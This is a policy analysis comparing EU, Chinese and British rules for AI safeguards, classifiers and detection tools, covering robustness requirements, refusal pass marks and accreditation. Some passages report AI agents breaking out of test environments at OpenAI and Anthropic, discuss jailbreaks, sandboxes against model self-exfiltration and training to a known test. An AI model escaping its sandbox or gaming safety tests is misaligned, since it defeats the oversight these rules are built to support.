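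### Eight examples and no required safeguard

The main requirement for safeguards fits in one sentence. They must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Samwald and colleagues then list examples:

- cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs
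- training the model to refuse certain requests
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users
- giving other parties tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for making networks of AI agents safe, such as identification for each model
- emerging methods, such as making the model's reasoning visible or stopping it from undermining its other safeguards.

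A developer could comply without a classifier or staged access if it showed that other safeguards worked. This would be hardest for open-weight models. Safeguards must suit the method of release, so the developer of an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would have to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the model, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

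The code's glossary gives "appropriate" a somewhat firmer meaning by referring to best practice and the state of the art. Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art goes beyond it. If every leading company checked answers together with questions, a developer that checked them separately would struggle to defend its classifier as appropriate. The standard therefore changes with the technology, and the companies that officials judge by it also help to set it.

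The rules against theft of a model's weights are much more detailed. They include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. These are design standards, but a developer may replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The code also requires the developer to plan for an attacker at least as capable as a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. For jailbreaks, the developer chooses which attacker to plan for when it writes its scenarios. Computer security has had decades to settle on common measures, which probably explains most of the difference.

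### What the AI Office learns, and when

The developer must test its safeguards with state-of-the-art methods and check whether they work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them and how likely they are to weaken. The more its release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be, so a classifier that is the only barrier to a dangerous capability needs the most thorough test. Testers must get adequate computing power and model access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

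Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer only has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Few people can competently attack a frontier classifier, so this second exception could matter a great deal.

After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least protected version. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections should encourage more researchers to report jailbreaks.

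Signatories report the results to the AI Office. The report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also disclose whether outside parties, including governments, informed the decision to release. An American signatory that retrained a classifier after talks with the Commerce Department would probably have to mention those talks, unless US national security law required it to redact them.

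The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it. The report is due by launch day, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. If a deliberate change would do this, the developer must update the report before launching the change. Slightly loosening a classifier might not require an update, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether it does.

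A developer must report a serious incident within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. A jailbreak that nobody has misused has no reporting deadline of its own, although it may be a "near miss" that requires an updated report.

### Independent chairs and three drafts

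Outside experts wrote the code in four working groups, three of which produced the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those three covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

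The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Participants and observers could comment in writing on the second until 15 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For the third, the chairs also planned workshops with developers, according to the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The companies that would have to follow the code therefore had their own channel to its drafters.

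In the second draft, the chairs were still refining the commitments, measures and key performance indicators. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, each with measures, but no key performance indicators. Officials therefore have no agreed indicator for judging whether a classifier is "sufficiently robust".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. By August 2026, most of the relevant developers had signed and were following it, according to the European Commission. A company that refuses still has to meet Article 55 and must find its own way to show that it does. Signing gives a company a clearer way to show compliance, though by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence.

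### What the Commission can order

The Commission's formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but newer models such as Fable 5 and Astra have no grace period.

Officials can demand information, evaluate a model themselves and then request changes. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model.

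The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, whereas British and American testers have depended on the developer's consent. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging of the officials' work, which would keep the test prompts secret so that the developer could not train its classifier to pass the next test.

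The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what may follow. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request three things from a developer:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- safeguards, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
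- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item in Article 93 does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order a better classifier under Article 93. Read literally, the article sets no such condition for a recall, so the Commission could take a model off the market without the evaluation it would need to order a repair. A court would probably expect it to consider the milder measure first, since EU law requires officials to act proportionately.

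The word "request" understates this power. The Commission describes it as "requiring risk mitigation measures", and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

Article 93 does not settle how specific an order may be. Officials could demand a result, such as stopping a particular jailbreak, or perhaps require a particular design.

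### Commitments that become binding

The last paragraph of Article 93 comes closest to negotiating a safeguard. The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests any measure. If the developer offers to implement safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. EU competition authorities have long settled cases in a similar way.

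For example, a developer might offer a classifier that blocks a reported technique in 99% of attempts and have outsiders retest it every month. If the Commission accepted, the offer would bind the company to a numerical performance standard, which the code lacks. Rivals could learn from the standard if the Commission published enough detail, but they would not have to meet it.

Settling lets the developer propose a safeguard that it knows how to build, and gives the Commission an enforceable promise without a long dispute over whether the developer broke the law. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. It may also reopen them if the developer supplied misleading information, which matters because the developer knows much more about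 the classifier than the Commission does.

In an urgent case, the Commission may order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a developer appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This power is the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's June letter, but the Commission would have to identify the apparent breach. A jailbreak alone might not be one, since the Act does not require perfect safeguards. A developer might also challenge the power in court, because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in Article 93.

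### Enforcement up to December 2026

For the first year after the duties took effect in August 2025, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risk assessments and safeguards with developers. In August 2026, the Commission called these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would continue them. The formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

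On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

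Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many break-ins their models had carried out during tests that summer and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident won't help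 much.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or any binding commitments.

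Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption includes pre-release testing. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources said that officials could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports the broader reading, because signatories agree to manage risks over a model's entire life, including before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

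The outcome will determine whether the Commission can enforce safeguards inside a laboratory. It may show little about classifiers on public models, because these breaches did not result from customers jailbreaking a model.

### Vague terms, missing standards and a small staff

Critics can fairly call the code vague, because words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently robust" leave the hardest decisions to the developer, and two companies can reach different conclusions from the same test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The drafters had a good reason not to prescribe a design, since it could soon be outdated, but that is a weaker reason for leaving out tests. Officials could specify how long testers must try to break a classifier,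 and what access they must have, without specifying how the classifier works.

European technical standards could eventually fill this gap. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one can presume that it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The code is meant to serve until such a standard exists. None seems to exist yet for models with systemic risk, and in August the Commission was still referring developers to the code. Standards are also late for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay the duties on those systems until standards were ready, and a version of it became law in July 2026. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over frontier models.

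The code burdens developers with a safety framework, reports, outside tests and, for their most capable models, updates at least every six months. Smaller companies may write shorter reports, and any developer can reuse earlier assessments that still apply. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and hire outside testers, so the code probably adds less work for them than for a newcomer.

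Safeguards also burden the users they block, which the code barely addresses. Its opening principles encourage methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it sets no limit on false positives. A developer could satisfy the robustness requirement with a classifier as strict as Fable 5's biology classifier was at launch.

Enforcement is the most serious weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe puts the number working on AI safety at 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees. Pour Demain, a research group that Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can send questions to 30 companies, but properly testing one company's classifiers by attacking them could occupy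 several of its experts for weeks. Strict enforcement against American companies could also provoke President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them.

The Commission can hire independent experts to carry out evaluations, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Many of the people with the most experience breaking frontier safeguards do that work for the developers.

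## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

Chinese regulators set numerical thresholds, whereas the European code uses phrases such as "sufficiently robust". Under a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, a public chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. These performance standards limit both missed harmful requests and wrongful refusals. But most of the risks they cover are political or social, and a provider can run the tests without including any questions about weapons or hacking.

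The national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards developed the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, from its earlier technical document, TC260-003. The committee released a preliminary draft of that document in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation of the final version. The government issued the national standard in April 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it.

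### What a service has to pass

The company that offers the chatbot prepares most of the test itself.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
| Questions that test whether answers are safe | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of answers acceptable, in samples of at least 1,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused, in a sample of at least 300 |
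| Questions the model must answer | 500 | At most 5% refused, in a sample of at least 300 |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. People grade one sample of answers, and software grades another. The pass mark is 90%, so up to one answer in ten may contain a listed risk. This looks lenient, but the standard defines generated content as the model's original output, before any further processing, which may partly explain the pass mark. A filter could later remove some of the bad answers before users saw them.

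The standard also covers classifiers, which it calls classification models. Providers use them to filter training data and grade answers, and the classifiers must cover all 31 risks. Providers must also screen user input with keywords, classifiers and other means. The standard sets no minimum detection rate for classifiers, so a provider with a weak classifier could still pass if it had trained its generative model well.

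The pass marks apply to a bank of prepared questions, and the test method does not require anyone to attack the model. If the model refuses a question, the tester does not have to reword it and try again, although British and American testers would. Providers must still monitor their services for adversarial inputs.

### Mostly political and social risks

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and the promotion of terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. Of the rest, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The questions that a model must refuse need to cover only the first two groups, the 17 risks that concern political and social content.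 China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the standard protects users to some extent but prioritizes the regime's political security.

The questions that a model must answer are also largely about China. They have to cover its political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse everything political. The chatbot has to distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones and answer the permitted ones acceptably. However, the question bank need not include any questions about microbiology or computer security, so a classifier that blocked nearly all biology questions, as Fable 5's did at launch, might still pass.

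The 5% limit on refusals applies only to questions that a model must answer. The Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described it more broadly, reporting that models should not reject more than 5% of the questions put to them. Given 300 questions it must answer and 300 it must refuse, a chatbot that answered and refused correctly every time would reject half of them.

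### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The main pass marks stayed the same, but some of them lost formal status. The 90% rule is still in the body of the standard. The two refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are now in an appendix "for reference", and so is the list of 31 risks, which was a binding ("normative") part of the 2024 document. The Chinese original, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also marks both appendices as informative.

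The new appendix covers testing in much more detail, with a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance for each requirement. The question banks must now cover every language and type of content that the service supports, although there is no minimum number of questions per language. The committee also added checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for models that run on a user's device.

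The 2025 text also dropped several provisions of the 2024 document. The earlier document required a company building on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator, and to assess whether its supply of chips was secure. It also let companies use different safeguards if they proved these were equally effective. A provider can probably still argue for an alternative to anything in the reference appendix, but the 2025 text no longer says so.

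The April 2025 text seems not to have been revised in the first months of 2026. CSET's translation, dated 28 May, uses that text and mentions no later version.

### How a recommended standard becomes a condition of launch

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, so a company does not break the law simply by departing from it. The pressure to comply comes from the Interim Measures, a binding regulation on generative AI that China issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

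The standard describes what that assessment should contain. TC260-003 told providers to test themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed, and the 2025 standard states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that since 2023 companies have had to file all public-facing models before launch. A company that ignores the pass marks therefore risks a delay to its filing.

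Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms only have to register their assessments (quoted in Bit Wise, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and their accounts are much closer to Sheehan's view.

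### Rounds of testing with local regulators

The registry began in 2022 as a formality for recommendation algorithms, whose providers had to file within ten working days of starting a service. The 2023 rules have almost the same wording, but according to Bit Wise, officials added a second, much harder registration for public chatbots and image generators. The company submits its self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again.

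A company negotiates by changing its model until officials stop objecting. It cannot formally fail, but the process can take a long time. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), but they have not published their questions or pass mark. A company that reaches 95% on its own questions therefore doesn't know whether that will be enough.

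Companies also had some influence over the standard before it applied to them. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 text, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Bit Wise conducted the interviews between April and June 2024, so they describe practice under TC260-003, not the national standard. The lawyers disagreed about who ran the tests. Some said that provincial regulators ran their own, others said those regulators only forwarded documents to Beijing, and a few had heard that the CAC outsourced the testing. One lawyer said the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and considering a lighter process for less risky models.

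Registration has sped up since then. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025, according to the regulator's figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 435 applications, which include products that call an already filed model. The government publishes only successful filings, so these figures do not give a pass rate. CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

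### How often a weak service passes

A pass mark of 95% doesn't mean that every service that passes refuses 95% of forbidden questions, because a sample can be lucky. Suppose a service would refuse 94% of all the forbidden questions that someone might ask. It should fail. In a sample of 300 it passes if it answers no more than 15, and the chance of that is

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 15

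where X is the number of forbidden questions that it answers. The result is about 28%. If the tester used all 500 questions in a minimum-sized bank, the service would pass about one time in five. Both calculations treat the questions as independent.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions | Chance of passing with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 28% | 20% |
| 95% | 57% | 55% |
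| 96% | 85% | 89% |

Repeated tests make this problem worse. If a provider with a true rate of 94% drew three fresh samples of 300 questions and reported the best result, it would pass over 60% of the time. Keeping that provider's chance of passing a single test below 5% would require a sample of about 1,600 questions, more than three times as many as the standard requires in the bank.

A service that meets both limits can also fail by chance. If it refuses 96% of forbidden questions and 4% of permitted ones, it would fail at least one of the two tests about 28% of the time. To be 99% sure of passing the test on forbidden questions, a company needs a true refusal rate of about 97.3%. It therefore has a reason to make its chatbot somewhat stricter than the standard requires, though the limit on wrongful refusals restricts how strict it can be.

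These errors matter most for services close to the passing threshold. A service that refused only 90% of forbidden questions would almost never pass. The provider also writes the question bank, and a larger sample can't correct for questions that are too easy.

### Preparing for a known test

Providers know the categories, the minimum number of questions in each and the pass marks. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the test method does not require providers to keep their training questions out of the final test. A model could learn to refuse particular wordings and still answer the same questions when they are worded in ways it has not seen. Monthly updates to the question banks and testing by officials with their own questions reduce this problem.

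Companies can also pay agencies to help train their chatbots for the government's test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. This coaching can serve the test's purpose, since the government wants models that refuse these questions. But a company with a limited budget will spend it on what officials measure, which is mostly political content.

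The evidence on Chinese chatbots fits that pattern. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three of them, using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, that found refusals or answers that followed the official line. The results were almost identical in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. But Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal that recent tests in English had found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak than American ones, and he thinks determined users can still trick them into revealing dangerous information (Woo 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*). The lack of an adversarial test may be one reason they are easier to jailbreak, though American companies may also spend more on preventing jailbreaks.

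Foreign researchers told Woo that the Chinese approach also has benefits, since Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures: they produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared. Companies evidently apply many of these safeguards only in the hosted service.

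### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

The 2024 document mentioned the risks that most concern American and European officials. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks, and the committee left the passage out of the 2025 standard.

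The remaining cybersecurity requirements mostly protect the service from outsiders. Providers must watch for injection attacks and data theft, audit their code and check their models for backdoors. They do not have to measure whether the model can help a user break into somebody else's system. Providers could put a question about making a bomb in the question bank under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require one. A chatbot could therefore reach every pass mark and still give useful help with a cyber attack or a pathogen.

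GB/T 45654-2025 does not specify how well a developer's classifier must block requests about pathogens or exploits. This omission does not prove that Chinese officials ignore such dangers, since the standard is mainly for services that can influence public opinion. Woo reports that the authorities have added AI to the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

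## Britain's power to require accredited detection technology

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets a regulator order a company to use a particular detection product. The power applies to social media, messaging and search services, not to the safeguards of frontier models, and it covers only terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse content. It is a useful comparison because British officials have had to decide how accurate a classifier should be before the state may require a company to use it.

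Ofcom, the communications regulator, holds this power and calls such an order a Technology Notice. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had issued one.

### From a published standard to a notice

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out most of the steps.

1. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology takes Ofcom's advice, then approves and publishes minimum standards of accuracy.
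2. Ofcom, or somebody it appoints, accredits a product that meets the standards. The product's maker has to apply, and Ofcom cannot compel it to.
3. Ofcom appoints a "skilled person" to report on whether a particular platform needs a notice and what the notice might require.
4. Ofcom sends the platform a warning notice, and the platform can object.
5. If Ofcom still thinks a notice is necessary and proportionate, it issues one. The notice gives the platform a reasonable time to comply and can then apply for up to 36 months.
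6. The platform can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which hears many challenges to decisions by public bodies.

To decide what is necessary and proportionate, Ofcom must consider how much illegal content the service carries, how severe the harm is, and what the service already does about that content. It must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and whether a less intrusive measure would significantly reduce the illegal content.

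A notice about terrorism can cover only content that users share publicly, while one about child abuse can also cover private messages. If no suitable product exists for child abuse content, Ofcom can order the platform to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find one.

Ofcom accredits individual products. Cyacomb, a detection software maker, argued that the Act might allow accreditation of a whole technique, such as hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Ofcom replied that Parliament would have said so more clearly, and that general accreditation could undermine checks on whether each maker had tested its own product. Ofcom's position seems right, because two products that use the same technique can differ a lot in accuracy.

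Ofcom also writes codes of practice, which are much less prescriptive. A platform that follows a code counts as complying with the relevant duties. Platforms can instead use other measures if they record them and explain how they meet those duties. A code can recommend a kind of detection technology but cannot recommend using it to analyse private messages.

### Auditing the evidence or testing the product

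In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on two ways to judge accuracy. Assessors would audit every product by grading evidence from its maker. Products that passed might then face independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a contractor would run all products of the same type on the same data and compare the results with set thresholds.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote, estimated what each option would cost.

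| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent testing would cost more partly because it needs a collection of illegal images. The law lets few organisations handle such material, and people PUBLIC consulted preferred to keep the images on the tester's own premises rather than in the cloud.

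In May 2026, Ofcom chose the audit alone and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). It wanted to avoid undue cost and to set standards no higher than necessary, because it cannot require any product if none meets them.

The decision leaves Ofcom dependent on the makers' own tests. Some respondents wanted it to require makers to test on particular datasets. Ofcom answered that even then it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether a maker had run the tests honestly or had used extra processing to improve the results artificially. That is a good reason not to prescribe datasets in an audit, but an even better reason to have someone other than the maker run the tests. The legal difficulty of holding the images is a stronger objection to this than the cost, which seems a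 weak one when a single notice could subject millions of people's messages to scanning.

### What a score of 80 means

In Ofcom's draft standards, assessors ask questions under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each answer gets 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for missing or apparently misleading evidence. The assessors convert the points to a score out of 100 for each objective and each principle.

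Ofcom proposed that a product must score at least 80 on performance metrics, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle. It must also score at least 60 overall, but any product that scores 60 on each principle meets this requirement, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores.

A score of 80 measures how good the evidence is, not the percentage of illegal images the product catches. The draft sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate, although the maker must test for false positives and report the results. A product that catches 70% of illegal images and one that catches 95% could both get full marks if their makers had tested them thoroughly and shown that the results suited the intended use.

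A product can also pass despite scoring zero on some questions. Suppose Ofcom asks five questions about performance metrics, each worth up to five points. A product that gets full marks on four and zero on the fifth scores 20 out of 25, or 80 out of 100, and passes that objective even if the zero was for misleading evidence. One robustness objective covers adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool the product. If that objective also had five questions, a product could score zero on three of them and still reach 40 out of 100, which would be enough if it did well enough elsewhere on robustness.

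For the product's maker, this is largely a process standard, in which good testing and documentation earn a high score. For a platform that receives a notice, it is a design standard, because the notice specifies which product to use. Neither company has to meet a stated detection rate, unlike a Chinese chatbot provider that follows the national standard.

### The scheme in late 2026

The government published the final standards on 4 September 2026, according to the notice page for *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The minister did not have to follow Ofcom's draft. Ofcom can now accredit products but has not publicly announced any accreditations.

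PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up, and each accreditation to take 4 to 9 months after that. If Ofcom started setting it up when the standards came out in September 2026, the first accredited product would arrive between July 2027 and August 2028. Earlier preparation could bring this forward, but Ofcom would still have to obtain a skilled person's report and issue a warning notice before making any order.

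Ofcom has moved faster with its codes. Its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November, announced stronger measures for sites and apps. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will have to look for abuse images that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, though only in content users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

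### Encrypted messages

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. A classifier on the company's servers would receive only scrambled data, so to detect anything the company would have to weaken the encryption or check each message on the user's phone before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning.

Critics fear that either method would create weaknesses that others could exploit. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, said that Ofcom should assess the harm a detection tool could do by undermining encryption, and warned that attackers might reconstruct images from their fingerprints. Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors of abuse, thought the scheme did too little to prevent new cybersecurity risks for users. X, the social media company, wanted Ofcom to consider conflicts with privacy law during accreditation so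 that toolmakers could deal with them early.

Ofcom replied that it would consider these risks when deciding whether to issue a notice, because during accreditation it does not yet know where a platform might use the product. This is reasonable, since the same scanner could be fairly harmless on a public forum and dangerous in an encrypted app. But a company could spend months getting a product accredited before any official considers whether an encrypted service could use it safely.

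The government told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and where a product had met the accuracy standards. The Act requires accreditation but does not require Ofcom to consider technical feasibility. Ofcom has promised in its guidance to consider it, and must have regard to that guidance but can revise it. The assurance on feasibility is therefore weaker than the one on accuracy.

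In November 2026, while finalising its codes, Ofcom went further and said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". The implications for notices are less clear. A notice obliges a platform to make whatever changes to its service the accredited product needs to work effectively. A messaging app is arguably part of the service even though it runs on the user's phone, so a court might have to decide whether Ofcom could require a scanner inside the app.

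### False accusations

Mistakes matter more here than in most content moderation because platforms must report child abuse material to the National Crime Agency. A parent who sends a doctor a photograph of a child's rash could be reported to the police.

A hypothetical messaging service might carry a billion images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 950 true alarms and about a million false ones each day. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a product was that accurate, a tester would have to run it on about three million harmless images without a single false alarm.

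An independent test of false positives is practical because it can use harmless images, which anyone may hold. Ofcom could therefore have required one without using illegal material, and left only the detection rate to the audit. Hash matching should produce far fewer false positives than a classifier that judges new images, so the two would also need different false-positive limits.

Ofcom responded to concerns about users' rights by setting a higher pass mark for performance metrics than for other objectives and asking for evidence on false positives. A notice can also require a complaints procedure for users whose content the platform takes down, and the platform may have people check what the product flags. Human checks reduce wrongful reports, but they let strangers see private photographs, and a million alarms a day would overwhelm most teams.

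### What would carry over to a frontier model

The procedure would be the easiest part to apply to frontier AI. A developer would get a warning, the regulator's reasons and a chance to reply before an order took effect, whereas Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the security concern in June. A regulator would need a faster version for emergencies, since the British steps could easily take a year. The "best endeavours" order would also suit frontier AI, because a regulator may want protection against a new kind of misuse before anyone has built a good classifier for it.

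Independent testing of AI safeguards might be easier than testing in the British scheme, because holding a prompt that asks for an exploit is generally legal and UK AISI already attacks developers' classifiers to test them. The most sensitive biological and nuclear test material would still need careful handling.

The definition of harmful content would be much harder to transfer. British criminal law defines child abuse images, and a known image stays illegal. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's rule depends on which flaws other models can already find, so a request that its classifier should block in June may be acceptable by September. Terrorism content is a closer comparison. One respondent told Ofcom that such content lacks standard definitions and that moderators need context to avoid deleting too much. But platforms still judge it against a list of offences, which does not change when a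 rival releases a new product.

A second problem is that attackers would adapt. People who share illegal images also adapt, and Ofcom's draft covers this in one of its sixteen objectives. A test of a frontier classifier would have to focus on it, because a jailbreaker can try again within seconds and learn from each refusal. Accreditation would also struggle to keep up with repairs. Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks in June, while PUBLIC expected a single accreditation to take at least four months. PUBLIC suggested accrediting one version of a product and repeating the process after significant updates. With a frontier model, the regulator could end up requiring a version with a known jailbreak while the repaired one waited for approval.

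A regulator also could not simply order one developer to install another's classifier. Anthropic's probes read its own model's internal computations, so they would not work on a different model without retraining. Other developers could use a classifier that reads only text, but it would probably be weaker in at least some cases, and requiring it would then make their models less safe.

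## Where the rules agree and differ on what to specify and how to test it

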